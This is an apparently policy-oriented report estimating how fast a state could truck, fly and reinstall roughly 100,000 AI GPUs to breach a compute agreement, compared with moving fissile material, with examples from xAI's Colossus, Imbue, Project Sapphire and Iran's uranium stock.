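The trailer's floor is full when the load is still less than half the weight limit. European trailers are shorter, about 13.6 meters, and hold 38 boxes in a single layer, so the move would take 329 loads. With some wasted space and some half-full trucks, 300 to 400 loads is a sensible planning range.

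Stacking the boxes two high would halve the number of loads. Two boxes stand 1.94 meters tall, and 88 servers weigh 16.8 tonnes, so height and weight both allow it. The lower box might not withstand another server bouncing on top of it for hundreds of kilometers, but a crew could fit a plywood deck on beams across the trailer to support the upper boxes.

Leaving the servers in their racks uses trailer space even better and saves labor. A trailer can carry 28 racks of four servers, or 112 servers, before it reaches 20 tonnes, compared with 44 servers in a single layer of boxes. The fleet would then need only 112 loads. However, the risk of damage is greater, and the racks need ramps or lift gates that can take 700 kg.

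The Boeing 747-8 Freighter, one of the largest cargo aircraft in regular service, can lift about 137 tonnes, so moving 2,390 tonnes would take 18 flights if the servers were loaded densely enough. The aircraft holds 34 large cargo pallets on its main deck and 12 lower ones in its belly, and about seven server boxes fit on each pallet in one layer. With two layers on the main deck and one below, it carries 560 servers weighing 107 tonnes, and moving all the servers takes 23 flights. With single layers throughout, moving them takes 39 flights.

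The table compares these loads with newer hardware of the same computing capacity. The rack figures assume that racks travel upright. The compute tray figures count only weight, so packaging would raise them.

| Load | Mass (tonnes) | Truckloads | 747-8 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed DGX H100 servers, one layer | 2,390 | 285 | 39 |
| Boxed DGX H100 servers, two layers where they fit | 2,390 | 143 | 23 |
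| Racks of four DGX H100 servers | 2,210 | 112 | 17 |
| GB300 NVL72 racks | 820 | 43 | 7 |
| GB300 compute trays only | 290 | 15 | 3 |

None of these quantities would strain a large country's freight system. Servers already travel from factory to customer as boxed or crated freight, in very large volumes. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025) reports that Meta's Dan Rabinovitsj, speaking at an industry conference in 2025, described AI supercomputers as products now built by the hundreds every day. If a supercomputer in this sense is roughly one rack, the 550 GB300 racks that match the reference fleet are a few days' production, a quantity the industry already ships routinely.

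### Door-to-door times

A truck that averages 80 km/h covers 500 km in a little over six hours. American rules allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel after 10 hours off duty, so one driver can deliver the load on the day it leaves. A 4,000 km trip takes 50 hours of driving, which a single driver can complete in nearly four days, including four overnight rests and short breaks. European rules normally allow nine hours of driving a day, so the same trip would take about four and a half days.

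Two drivers taking turns, or a relay of drivers, can cover the distance in about two and a half days. A government in the middle of a breakout could also suspend its driving rules, but tired drivers have more accidents, and a trailer with 44 servers carries about $11 million worth of GPUs. Most states would probably prefer a relay and might add an armed escort.

Flying 4,000 km takes about five hours, but trucks must first take the servers to an airport, where handlers load the boxes onto aircraft pallets and secure them with nets. After landing, handlers unload the pallets and a truck delivers the servers. The whole trip can realistically take about a day if staff at both airports are expecting the cargo. For a 500 km move, driving is faster because the airport handling alone takes longer than the drive.

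Flying 10,000 km across an ocean takes 12 or 13 hours, plus a refueling stop, because a fully loaded 747-8 has a range of roughly 8,000 km. Customs and security checks might bring the total to two or three days. A ship would take several weeks, including time in port, although one large container ship could carry the whole fleet of servers in a small part of its hold. Either way, the state would have to get the servers out of another country. If that country still supported the agreement, its refusal to release them would matter far more than the travel time.

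These times are for a single load. The time to move the whole fleet also depends on how many vehicles the state has, because trucks and aircraft must return for more loads. The next table assumes 285 truckloads or 23 flights.

| Journey | One load | Whole fleet, enough trucks for one trip | Whole fleet, limited vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km by truck | 8 to 10 hours | 1 day | 5 days with 100 trucks |
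| 4,000 km by truck, one driver | 4 days | 4 days | 20 days with 100 trucks |
| 4,000 km by truck, two drivers | 2.5 days | 2.5 days | 12 days with 100 trucks |
| 4,000 km by air | about 1 day | – | 5 days with five aircraft |
| 10,000 km over an ocean by air | 2 to 3 days | – | 10 to 11 days with five aircraft |

With 100 trucks, moving the fleet takes three waves. Each truck can return for its next load within two days on a 500 km route, but needs eight days on a 4,000 km route with one driver, so a shortage of trucks delays a long move much more. Large trucking companies own thousands of vehicles, so a government that can requisition or hire them nationally should be able to find 285. Musk's crew ran out of trucks because they were looking in one city during Christmas week.

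Freighters are scarcer. Boeing built only about a hundred 747-8 Freighters, and the airlines that own them keep them busy. A state without any could use military transports or smaller freighters such as the Boeing 777 Freighter, which lifts around 102 tonnes and would need at least 24 flights to carry the weight of the server fleet. An air crash would destroy more servers than a road accident, since a 747-8 with 560 servers carries 4.5 percent of the fleet.

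A state in a hurry has little reason to choose air for a domestic move if it has enough trucks. Over 4,000 km, the first servers arrive about a day and a half sooner by air than in a truck with two drivers, but the last servers arrive later because five aircraft need several days to carry everything. Flying would be more useful for moving the first tenth of the fleet early, or for a country whose sites are on different islands.

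### Loading many sites at once

How much time the state saves by loading at many sites in parallel depends on how many people and lifts it can find. If a crew of three with one lift can disconnect, unrack and pack a server in half an hour, the whole fleet needs 6,250 crew-hours of work, however the servers are divided among sites. This rate is an assumption, and the first servers at each site would surely take longer.

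At ten sites with 1,250 servers each, five crews per site would finish in 125 hours, or just over five days of working around the clock. At 125 sites with 100 servers each, five crews per site would finish in ten hours, because the work would be shared among 1,875 people instead of 150. To match that speed, each of the ten larger sites would need 188 people and 63 lifts working at once in aisles made for a few technicians. The loading docks would also be crowded, since each larger site would have to fill 29 trucks, compared with three at a site with 100 servers.

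Lifts may be harder to find than people. A data center that normally replaces servers only occasionally might own one or two. With one lift and one crew working in shifts, emptying a site with 100 servers would take 50 hours. The crew could instead roll out all 25 racks without a lift, which would take less than three hours at the Sacramento rate.

Small sites leave some trailer space unused. A hundred boxed servers fill two trailers and a quarter of another, so 125 sites need 375 truckloads if no truck collects from more than one site, compared with 290 for ten sites. The extra trucks travel at the same time as the others, so they add cost but little delay.

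Coordinating 125 sites is harder than coordinating ten. Local staff might refuse to help, or a winter storm might close a road. But each site holds less than 1 percent of the fleet, so a few late shipments matter little. If six of the 125 sites delivered nothing, the loss would be about the same as in the earlier example of 5 percent breakage.

Collection becomes slow only when sites are much smaller. If the fleet were spread across 6,250 sites with two servers each, a trailer would have to visit 22 of them to fill up. At an hour per stop and half an hour of driving between stops, that would take 33 hours, or about three days for one driver working 14 hours a day. The same 285 trucks could still collect everything if each carried its own crew and lift. The state could collect the servers faster by sending more, smaller vans, up to one per site, but it would then need thousands of crews who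 knew where to go and what to unplug.

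## Reinstalling servers at a prepared site

Once all 12,500 servers of the reference fleet are in the same building, technicians must rack, connect and test them before the state can train on them together. Racking a server takes minutes, but getting thousands of servers to work as one machine is much less predictable. Companies that have built new clusters have published a fair amount about what goes wrong.

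### From the loading dock to the rack

Nvidia advises customers to have a secure receiving room near the loading dock and separate from the data hall. Crews unpack the servers there to keep cardboard and shrink-wrap out of the hall. If 500 boxed servers arrived every day, crews would have to remove about 400 cubic meters of empty boxes a day, and one day's backlog of unopened boxes would cover more than 400 square meters of floor.

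Two people with a lift can then put a server on its rails. The best figures for this work come from Selene, a supercomputer with 280 DGX A100 servers that Nvidia built in 2020. Nvidia planned for two technicians to install 20 servers a shift, according to *DGX A100 SuperPOD*, by the Nvidia architect Mike Houston. Shifts lasted four hours, according to ServeTheHome's *0 to Supercomputer NVIDIA Selene Deployment*, so the plan allowed 12 minutes a server. Nvidia had changed the packaging to suit a server lift, which made it easier to unbox and rack the machines.

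The DGX A100 weighs 123 kg, only 7 kg less than a DGX H100, so technicians should be able to rack the reference fleet at the same pace. One pair would need 2,500 hours to rack the whole fleet, and fifty pairs working eight hours a day would finish in just over six days. If the servers travel in their racks, the crew only has to roll each rack into place and secure it.

### Cables and coolant

Each server then needs power and network connections. In a training cluster, every GPU usually has its own network link, so technicians would have to connect 100,000 GPU links for the reference fleet. A DGX H100 has about 17 connections, including eight GPU links, six power cords, and a few links for storage and management. If each takes a minute, which is a guess, one person could connect a server in about 17 minutes.

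Cable length also limits where the servers can stand. Nvidia (2023) allows at most 50 meters of optical cable between a server and its first switch and recommends no more than 30 meters for the best performance. Repeaters cannot extend this distance. Links between switches can be longer, up to 500 meters. The crew therefore must put the servers where the site's designers planned for them, even if another part of the hall is easier to reach.

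For Selene, Nvidia specified set cable lengths so that the factory could bundle the cables in advance, and technicians only had to open the ends of each bundle and plug them in. Its engineers had learned to do this from building earlier clusters, when they twice tore out all the cabling, cutting through the cables because that was quicker than unplugging them.

Liquid-cooled machines must also be filled with coolant and checked for leaks. A technician using the kits in Lenovo's *Installation guidelines* releases the nitrogen from each tray and then pumps in coolant. Some leaks appear only after hours at working temperature and several cycles of heating and cooling, so RDP, an Indian hardware vendor, advises operators to treat the first days of heavy use as an extended leak test. Nvidia's GB200 racks have built-in leak detection. The reference fleet is air-cooled, so it doesn't need these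 steps.

### Software, testing and repairs

Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* is the most detailed public account of what happens next. Imbue, an AI company, set up a cluster of 511 Dell servers with 4,088 H100s. Its engineers installed an operating system on one server by hand and had that server install it on the others over the network. To do this reliably, they first had to collect every machine's hardware address. They could control each server remotely through a small management processor inside it, so most of this work did not require anyone in the hall.

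About 10 percent of the machines failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as broken power supplies, miswired cables and missing internal wires. Imbue describes this as typical of large GPU clusters. Many servers that booted could not handle real GPU work. To fix some of these 200-pound servers, technicians had to slide them out of their racks, remove the cables above the GPUs, take the GPUs out and put them back in. They also had to unplug and reconnect internal cables in around a quarter of the servers.

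The network was just as troublesome. A design mistake in the top layer had split it into eight separate networks. After the rewiring, hot air recirculated through gaps between the switches and overheated them. Many ports were then unreliable, but only when they carried traffic. Imbue eventually pushed as much data as possible through every port at once, and by the end of the day it had disabled the ports that failed or set them aside for repair.

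A state that prepares a site in advance can install the switches and cables before the breakout begins, but it can't test the network under load without servers, so many faults will stay hidden until the servers arrive. It could find bad ports and wiring mistakes by moving a small set of test servers from row to row, but this probably wouldn't reveal problems that appear only when the whole network is busy.

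Burn-in means running a server hard so that weak parts fail before it joins a training job. Sources disagree on how long it should take. At Selene, the average time from racking to the first user's job was four hours, according to Houston, including the connection check, software installation, burn-in and repairs. RDP says the usual practice is at least 72 hours, or five to seven days for large or liquid-cooled systems, with the last 48 hours free of errors. RDP's figures come from a marketing blog, but Crusoe, a cloud provider, also warns that skipping proper tests leads to unpredictable failures.

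| Step | What it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking and racking | Two technicians and a lift | 12 minutes a server |
| Connecting power and network | One technician | About 17 minutes a server (assumed) |
| Software, short burn-in and repairs | Mostly automatic | 4 hours on average at Selene |
| Long burn-in | Servers running unattended | 3 days, or 5 to 7 with liquid cooling |
| Full-load network test | The whole network | About a day at Imbue |
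| Diagnostic run across many servers | Groups of servers | 12 to 24 hours at Imbue |

Most of the long steps run unattended and can overlap, so they delay the first server by days but have little effect on how many servers the site can take in per day.

A state in a hurry could also cut these tests short and use the training run to find faults. Imbue found that training across many servers was the best way to expose certain power faults, because nothing else loads the GPUs, network, processors and drives all at once. Its software restarted a crashed run from the last saved point on the healthiest machines available. Before this software worked well, the team was training on 100 to 200 servers while repairs continued on the rest.

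That approach needs spare machines. Imbue kept 10 to 20 percent more servers than a run required. If the state did the same, it would train on 83,000 to 91,000 of its 100,000 H100s, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 13 or 14 days instead of 12.

### How fast xAI built Colossus

The fastest known installation on the scale of the reference fleet is xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Nvidia (2024) states that xAI and Nvidia built the facility and its 100,000-GPU computer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also gives 122 days and says others had told the company to expect 24 months.

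The 122 days cover converting the building and setting up its power, cooling, network and computers. xAI did not have to construct a building, because it moved into a disused Electrolux factory. Fortune (2024) reports that xAI also took some of Tesla's chip supply, so it did not have to wait for all of its chips.

The 122 days are hard to match to the calendar. At the beginning of September 2024, Musk announced that the cluster was online, and 122 days before that is early May. Fortune puts the choice of site in June. Either the count includes some work from before that choice, or it ends later than Musk's announcement. Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* somewhat supports a later finish, citing unnamed sources who said that xAI had all 100,000 GPUs online at the same time only in late September.

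The 19 days are more relevant here because they leave out the building work. According to HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It*, they run only from the setup of the hardware to its first use for training. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* is one of several accounts that treat them as the time to set up all 100,000 GPUs, citing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's own statement gives the day training began but doesn't say that all the GPUs were set up by then, and a company can start training on part of a cluster.

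Only some of the cluster's GPUs were probably in place when Musk declared it live on July 22, 2024. According to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that xAI had about 32,000 GPUs at the time, with the rest due by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's new world's fastest AI data center* reports a similar figure based on the power supply. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, identified 14 mobile generators in satellite images. At 2.5 megawatts each, they added 35 megawatts to the 8 from the grid, for a total of 43, roughly enough for 32,000 GPUs. Both articles rely on SemiAnalysis, so they don't confirm each other, but the limit on power is hard to dispute.

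If training started with 32,000 GPUs, xAI installed about 4,000 eight-GPU servers in 19 days, or 210 a day. If all 100,000 GPUs were in place, the rate was about 660 servers a day. Data Center Dynamics doubted that training had begun by July 22, because debugging takes time. If training began later, more GPUs might have been ready, so the true rate could be anywhere between these figures.

The servers also arrived already installed in liquid-cooled racks, each holding eight servers, or 64 GPUs. Crews rolled the racks into the hall, which avoided most of the unpacking and racking. xAI then went from 32,000 GPUs in late July to 100,000 in late September, a pace of only 130 servers a day. By that time it was waiting for electricity, since the site's permanent substation was still under construction. xAI says it later doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days, or about 136 servers a day.

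### Other fast installations

Nvidia's crews built the Selene supercomputer in three weeks, averaging about 13 servers a day, though pandemic rules kept the crews small and required people to stay six feet apart while cabling. On their best day they installed 60 servers, the most the loading dock could handle. Nvidia says a system of this class normally takes dozens of engineers a few months.

The best case from 2025 is OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the site received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips by December. At 72 chips to a rack, that is about 1,400 racks in six months, or eight a day, which equals the computing capacity of roughly 170 DGX H100s a day. The builders were still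 finishing parts of the site and receiving chips from the factory during those months, so installation at a prepared site could have been faster.

Smaller moves of existing machines, such as Hyperstack's one-day relocation, have gone faster still relative to their size.

| Installation | Eight-GPU servers | Days | Servers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, whole machine | 280 | 21 | 13 |
| Selene, best day | 60 | 1 | 60 |
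| Colossus, if training began on 32,000 GPUs | 4,000 | 19 | 210 |
| Colossus, if training began on 100,000 GPUs | 12,500 | 19 | 660 |
| Colossus, late July to late September 2024 | 8,500 | about 65 | 130 |
| Colossus, second 100,000 GPUs | 12,500 | 92 | 136 |
| Abilene, in DGX H100s of equal capacity | about 31,000 | about 180 | about 170 |

Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* claims that building a cluster of rack-scale GB200 machines from standard blocks cuts deployment from months to weeks. At the Colossus pace of 26 to 82 racks a day, a crew could roll in the 550 GB300 racks that match the reference fleet in one to three weeks, but at the Abilene pace it would take ten weeks. The crew would also have to fill and leak-test the liquid cooling system, which air-cooled servers don't require, and a single fault can put 72 GPUs out of action.

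Liquid cooling does not always slow repairs. The servers at Colossus have slide-out trays, like Nvidia's rack-scale machines, and technicians can undo the coolant connectors with one hand, according to Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster*. Supermicro makes the servers, so its account is favorable.

Software can also slow a cluster whose hardware works. Nvidia describes a GB200 installation where each training step for one kind of model took 12 to 14 percent longer than it should have, because the software ran inside virtual machines. Dense models ran within 3 percent of the expected speed. The larger slowdown would add about a day and a half to a 12-day run, so a state could start training and look for the cause later.

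### Installation rates for the reference fleet

A reasonable range for a prepared site is 200 to 650 servers a day, based on the two readings of Colossus. The slower rates in the table, from the later months at Memphis and from Abilene, reflect waits for construction and deliveries that a prepared site would no longer face. Installing the reference fleet would take 63 days at 200 servers a day, 25 days at an illustrative 500, and 19 days at 650.

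These rates assume that servers arrive as fast as the site can install them. The next table shows what the site would need for that. The dock figures assume that the docks work around the clock at the rate of Selene's best day, when two four-hour shifts received 60 servers, or 7.5 an hour.

| Servers a day | Days for 12,500 servers | Trailers a day | Docks like Selene's | Two-person racking teams, eight-hour shifts | Boot failures a day at 10 percent |
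|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 500 | 25 | 12 | 3 | 13 | 50 |
| 650 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 17 | 65 |

The dock that limited Selene belonged to a leased data center built for occasional deliveries. A large warehouse has dozens of doors, and a state designing a site for a rapid move would surely include enough. A rate of 650 would need 11 docks if they were open only eight hours a day, as at Selene.

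The labor limit is also fairly easy to raise. At 500 servers a day, racking takes 26 people and cabling about 18. If each boot failure takes two people two hours to repair, repairs take another 25. Including unloading, unpacking and supervision, the site might need 100 to 150 people a day. People who can diagnose problems in a cluster of this size are harder to find, because few have done it.

Testing slows installation mainly because faulty servers take up technicians and spare parts. With a three-day burn-in and 500 arrivals a day, 1,500 servers would be under test at any time, but they would already be in their final positions and wouldn't block new installations. Installing software can also cause delays. Imbue ran short of network bandwidth when it installed packages on 400 servers at once, so a site taking in 500 a day would benefit from local copies of all the software it installs.

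A slow installation also creates more repair work. Imbue's rule of thumb for the newest hardware is that 3 percent of machines break every week. If the reference fleet failed at that rate, there would be about 1,700 breakdowns during a 63-day installation and about 500 during a 19-day one.

The Colossus rates cover the time up to the start of training, so they already include at least some testing. If the state wanted a full burn-in and a test of the whole network, it would need a few more days after installing the last server. No obvious physical limit would prevent a state from installing more than 650 servers a day with more docks and crews, but no company has clearly done so.

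### Used servers and mixed hardware

All of these examples except the small moves involve new machines. Servers that a state has been running for a year or two should take less time to reinstall. Their weakest parts have already failed, and their owners have installed the operating system and fixed the firmware problems that slowed Imbue down.

The state would also know which machines to avoid. Imbue found that breakdowns were concentrated in a small number of servers that kept failing in different ways until someone repaired them properly, so it built a list of reliable machines for its large runs. Operators at dispersed sites would have similar records, and the state could leave the worst 5 percent behind or install them last.

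The journey cancels some of this advantage. Imbue thought that its servers' internal cables had come loose because technicians jostled them while working on the GPUs. Hundreds of kilometers in a truck might loosen them too. If a quarter of the servers in the reference fleet needed their cables reseated, and each repair took two people an hour, the total would be 6,250 person-hours. Reinstalling 500 servers a day would then require about 31 extra technicians. This would be a minor problem unless the state was short of trained staff, in which case it would cause a serious delay.

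Mixed hardware could be harder to reinstall. The reference fleet consists of identical servers, but real chips spread over 125 sites would probably come from several manufacturers and generations. Rails, power cords, network cards and management software differ between brands, and a server set up for Ethernet cannot simply be plugged into the InfiniBand network that many training clusters use. Imbue found that upgrading the firmware on only half of a cluster could disrupt the whole network.

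Colossus shows that one cluster can use different types of chip. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes it as a single cluster with about 200,000 H100s and H200s and some 30,000 GB200s. But xAI chose that hardware and designed the network for it. A state gathering whatever its sites held would do better to sort the servers by type before moving them, put each type in its own part of the hall and run the main job on the largest matching group. Inspectors' records would make the sorting easier, since an agreement of this kind requires the state to declare what it has.

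### How long it takes to prepare a site

A state without a prepared site would have to build a hall or convert an existing building. The reference fleet's servers draw up to 127 megawatts, and switches and storage bring the total to about 142 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses satellite images and permits to track the largest data centers in the United States. It counts construction as starting with the first visible land clearing or building work, and operation as starting when there are signs of electrical load or of a finished building with power and cooling. In Epoch's data, the time between the two ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). These sites are mostly being built up to a gigawatt, several times the power the reference fleet needs, but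 builders bring them online in stages. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

A finished building shell still needs considerable work before it is a prepared site. When Epoch has no better evidence, it allows 150 days from the completion of the roof to first operation, to cover fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Operation starts later still if cooling or power equipment is missing.

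Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, by country, how long it takes to bring a 100-megawatt data center into operation, which is slightly smaller than the reference fleet requires. They usually count from the project's announcement until its first part begins operating, and they assume another year to reach full capacity.

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
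| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These figures are partly judgment. In Epoch's data, US projects with their own power plants took an average of 13 months, and those that waited for a grid connection took 25. The authors raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because demand has lengthened the queue for connections and Epoch's data may overrepresent unusually fast projects. They have less confidence in their estimates for other countries. Individual projects also vary widely. OpenAI energized the 147-megawatt first phase at Abilene in 13 months, while Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100-megawatt site.

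The study's main finding is that time to power, the time until a data center has electricity and can run its chips, affects a project's returns more than any other factor examined. In its model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to build quickly, yet they still take about two years. A state with scattered chips and no site for them would face an equivalent wait, 12 to 38 times as long as the installation itself.

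Colossus is an exception that should worry other governments. If xAI spent 19 of the project's 122 days on the first racks, it needed only about 100 days to turn an empty factory into a site that could start training, with power for about a third of the planned GPUs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard the case as unrepresentative because xAI relied on mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits, but a government attempting a breakout could do both. If it had a large vacant building and could find enough generators and cooling equipment, the lack of a prepared site might delay it by three or four months instead of two years. Some of the site work could also be done while the servers were in transit.

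## Moving fissile material

At the rates xAI achieved, installing the reference fleet at a prepared site would take 19 to 63 days, plus a few days for loading and the first journey. The fissile material needed for a bomb is a much smaller load. Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and one truck can carry enough for a bomb, including packaging.

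### Where chips fit in the nuclear analogy

Sastry and colleagues compare producing an AI model to producing enriched uranium. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills refine it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, inspectors could monitor their steps, and the final products have peaceful and harmful uses.

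The comparison between chips and fissile material is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, because a chip does the processing and data is the material it processes. A single chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant. Fissile material corresponds to the trained model, since each is the finished product. A state that takes weapons-grade uranium out of storage has already done the enrichment, whereas a state that gathers 100,000 H100s still has to train the model.

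A trained model is far easier to move than uranium because it is a file. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with moderate expertise can use released weights without the computing power needed to train them. Information about bomb design has not had the same effect because its readers still lack the fissile material. Chips, like uranium, cannot be copied the way a file can, so inspectors can detect a removal by counting the chips or weighing the uranium.

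*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology and harder to detect than nuclear weapons programs. Hatz replies that differences can be informative too, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. Portability is one of the larger differences, and it is fairly easy to measure.

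### One bomb's worth

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that no material goes to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). For uranium below 20 percent, which needs further enrichment, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

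These amounts include the material a state would unavoidably lose during conversion and manufacturing. They are not critical masses, which are the minimum amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. A skilled weapon designer might need less than a significant quantity.

About 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kg of uranium-235. That is about the weight of one GB300 compute tray, but uranium is so dense that the metal takes up only about a liter and a half. The plutonium for a bomb would take up about half a liter.

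### What limits carriage

Packaging makes the load much bigger. If too much fissile material sits close together, an accidental chain reaction can start and give people nearby a lethal dose of radiation, even without a nuclear explosion. Water can make this more likely by slowing the neutrons that carry the reaction. Shippers therefore limit the amount in each container and use containers bulky enough to keep the material in one away from the material in the next.

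The containers that American technicians used to move uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994 were each about the size of a 55-gallon (208-liter) drum, but carried an average of only 4.9 kg of material, including 1.3 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity would need 19 of them. Assuming a loaded container weighs 100 to 200 kg, all 19 would weigh 2 to 4 tonnes and still fit in one truck.

Uranium that has never been in a reactor needs little shielding because it is only weakly radioactive. Plutonium needs tightly sealed containers because inhaling even a little is dangerous. Spent reactor fuel also contains plutonium, but it is so radioactive that operators handle it by remote control and ship it in casks weighing tens of tonnes. A state collecting its plutonium in this form would need cranes and special vehicles.

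How easily uranium can be packed also depends on its chemical form and condition. Uranium metal is fairly easy to pack. Enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature but turns to gas when heated. It reacts with moisture in the air to form a toxic acid, so it travels in sealed steel cylinders. Uranium left over from manufacturing may be wet or oily, and technicians must then dry it before packing it.

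Guards are the other main requirement, because thieves could carry off a valuable amount of material in a single vehicle. One truckload of H100 servers, by contrast, would contain far too few GPUs for a frontier training run.

### Project Sapphire

Project Sapphire, carried out in 1994, is a well-documented transfer of weapons-grade uranium. The material was at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, left over from an abandoned Soviet program to develop submarine reactors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) recounts that locks, gates and militiamen with dogs protected the plant. American officials considered improving security there but decided against it because of the cost and because they would never be sure it was enough.

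The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) later declassified its secret *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, which lists about 2,200 kg of material at the plant. The material included metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods and contaminated graphite, and was held in 1,032 containers of various shapes. It contained roughly 600 kg of uranium-235, or 24 significant quantities. A team of 31 people, 25 of them technicians, repacked everything into 448 drums. The report's dates give the following timeline.

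| Stage | Dates in 1994 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the team and equipment to Kazakhstan | October 8–10 | 3 |
| Setting up the equipment | October 11–13 | 3 |
| Repacking the uranium | October 14–November 11 | 29 |
| Resting and packing up the equipment | November 12–15 | 4 |
| Waiting for weather and aircraft | November 16–19 | 4 |
| Loading and flying to the United States | November 20–21 | 2 |

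The move took 45 days, and repacking took up nearly two-thirds of that time. The technicians worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, and filled about 18 drums a day, which held 24 kg of uranium-235, or almost one significant quantity. They had to bake much of the material to drive off water and oil, and then put it into small metal cans that went inside the drums.

The transport was fast once the aircraft arrived. Trucks carried the drums 18 miles (29 km) to the airport in two convoys. The roads were closed and brightly lit, and Kazakh special forces escorted the trucks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that loading an aircraft took several hours and the flight took 20 hours. Two C-5 Galaxy transports carried the uranium, refueling in the air. Trucks then took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the U.S. government planned to blend it down, according to the National Security Archive (2014).

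Most of the other delays had little to do with uranium. Blizzards forced aircraft to turn back, outdated forecasts and mechanical problems kept aircraft from arriving on two other days, and military staff could not explain what had happened to two of the five C-5s requested for the mission. DTRA also criticizes the team's leadership and communications. A convoy of server trucks could run into all of these problems.

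Fissile material can be moved faster than it was in Sapphire, where the team had to pack someone else's uranium, in many forms, to a standard suitable for air transport. A state moving its own material, already in suitable containers, could skip the 29 days of repacking. Its drums would not need testing as a group on arrival, unlike servers, which have to work together as one machine.

### Conversion time and detection goals

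After the material arrives, the state still has to turn it into bomb components. The IAEA estimates how long this takes for different starting materials and calls it the conversion time.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including mixtures and scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
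| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built all the facilities it needs, tested the processes with substitute materials, and made and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. This resembles the assumption of a prepared site for chips. However, conversion time excludes transport to the conversion plant and final assembly of the bomb, while reassembly time for chips consists mostly of carrying and installing them. For 28 kg of uranium metal, a day of transport would add only 10 to 14 percent to the conversion time.

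The IAEA uses conversion time to decide how quickly its inspectors should be able to detect missing material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these detection goals determine how often inspectors visit. The goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026).

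A month is longer than the conversion time for metal. If inspectors came every 30 days and had no cameras or seals, a state could remove uranium metal the day after a visit and have finished components about three weeks before the next one. The IAEA also uses surveillance equipment, which can shorten the delay before inspectors detect a removal. An AI agreement could set its inspection schedule the same way, based on the reassembly time plus the length of the training run.

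### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of such a compact load. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 4, 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The stock was UF6, and Iran kept material of this grade in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

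Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* similarly estimates that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Including the fluorine, the UF6 weighs about 650 kg. If each cylinder holds 25 kg, the whole stock would fit in 27 cylinders. If an empty cylinder weighs as much as its contents, the load comes to about 1.3 tonnes. Outer packaging for safe transport would increase that weight, perhaps several times over, but one large truck could probably still carry everything.

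The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation in July, signed an agreement in September on resuming inspections, and declared it terminated in November. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked for access to check the uranium. Iran did not grant it. Further American and Israeli attacks began on February 28.

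By June 2026, the IAEA had inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant again, but none of the enrichment sites. It could give no information on the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium.

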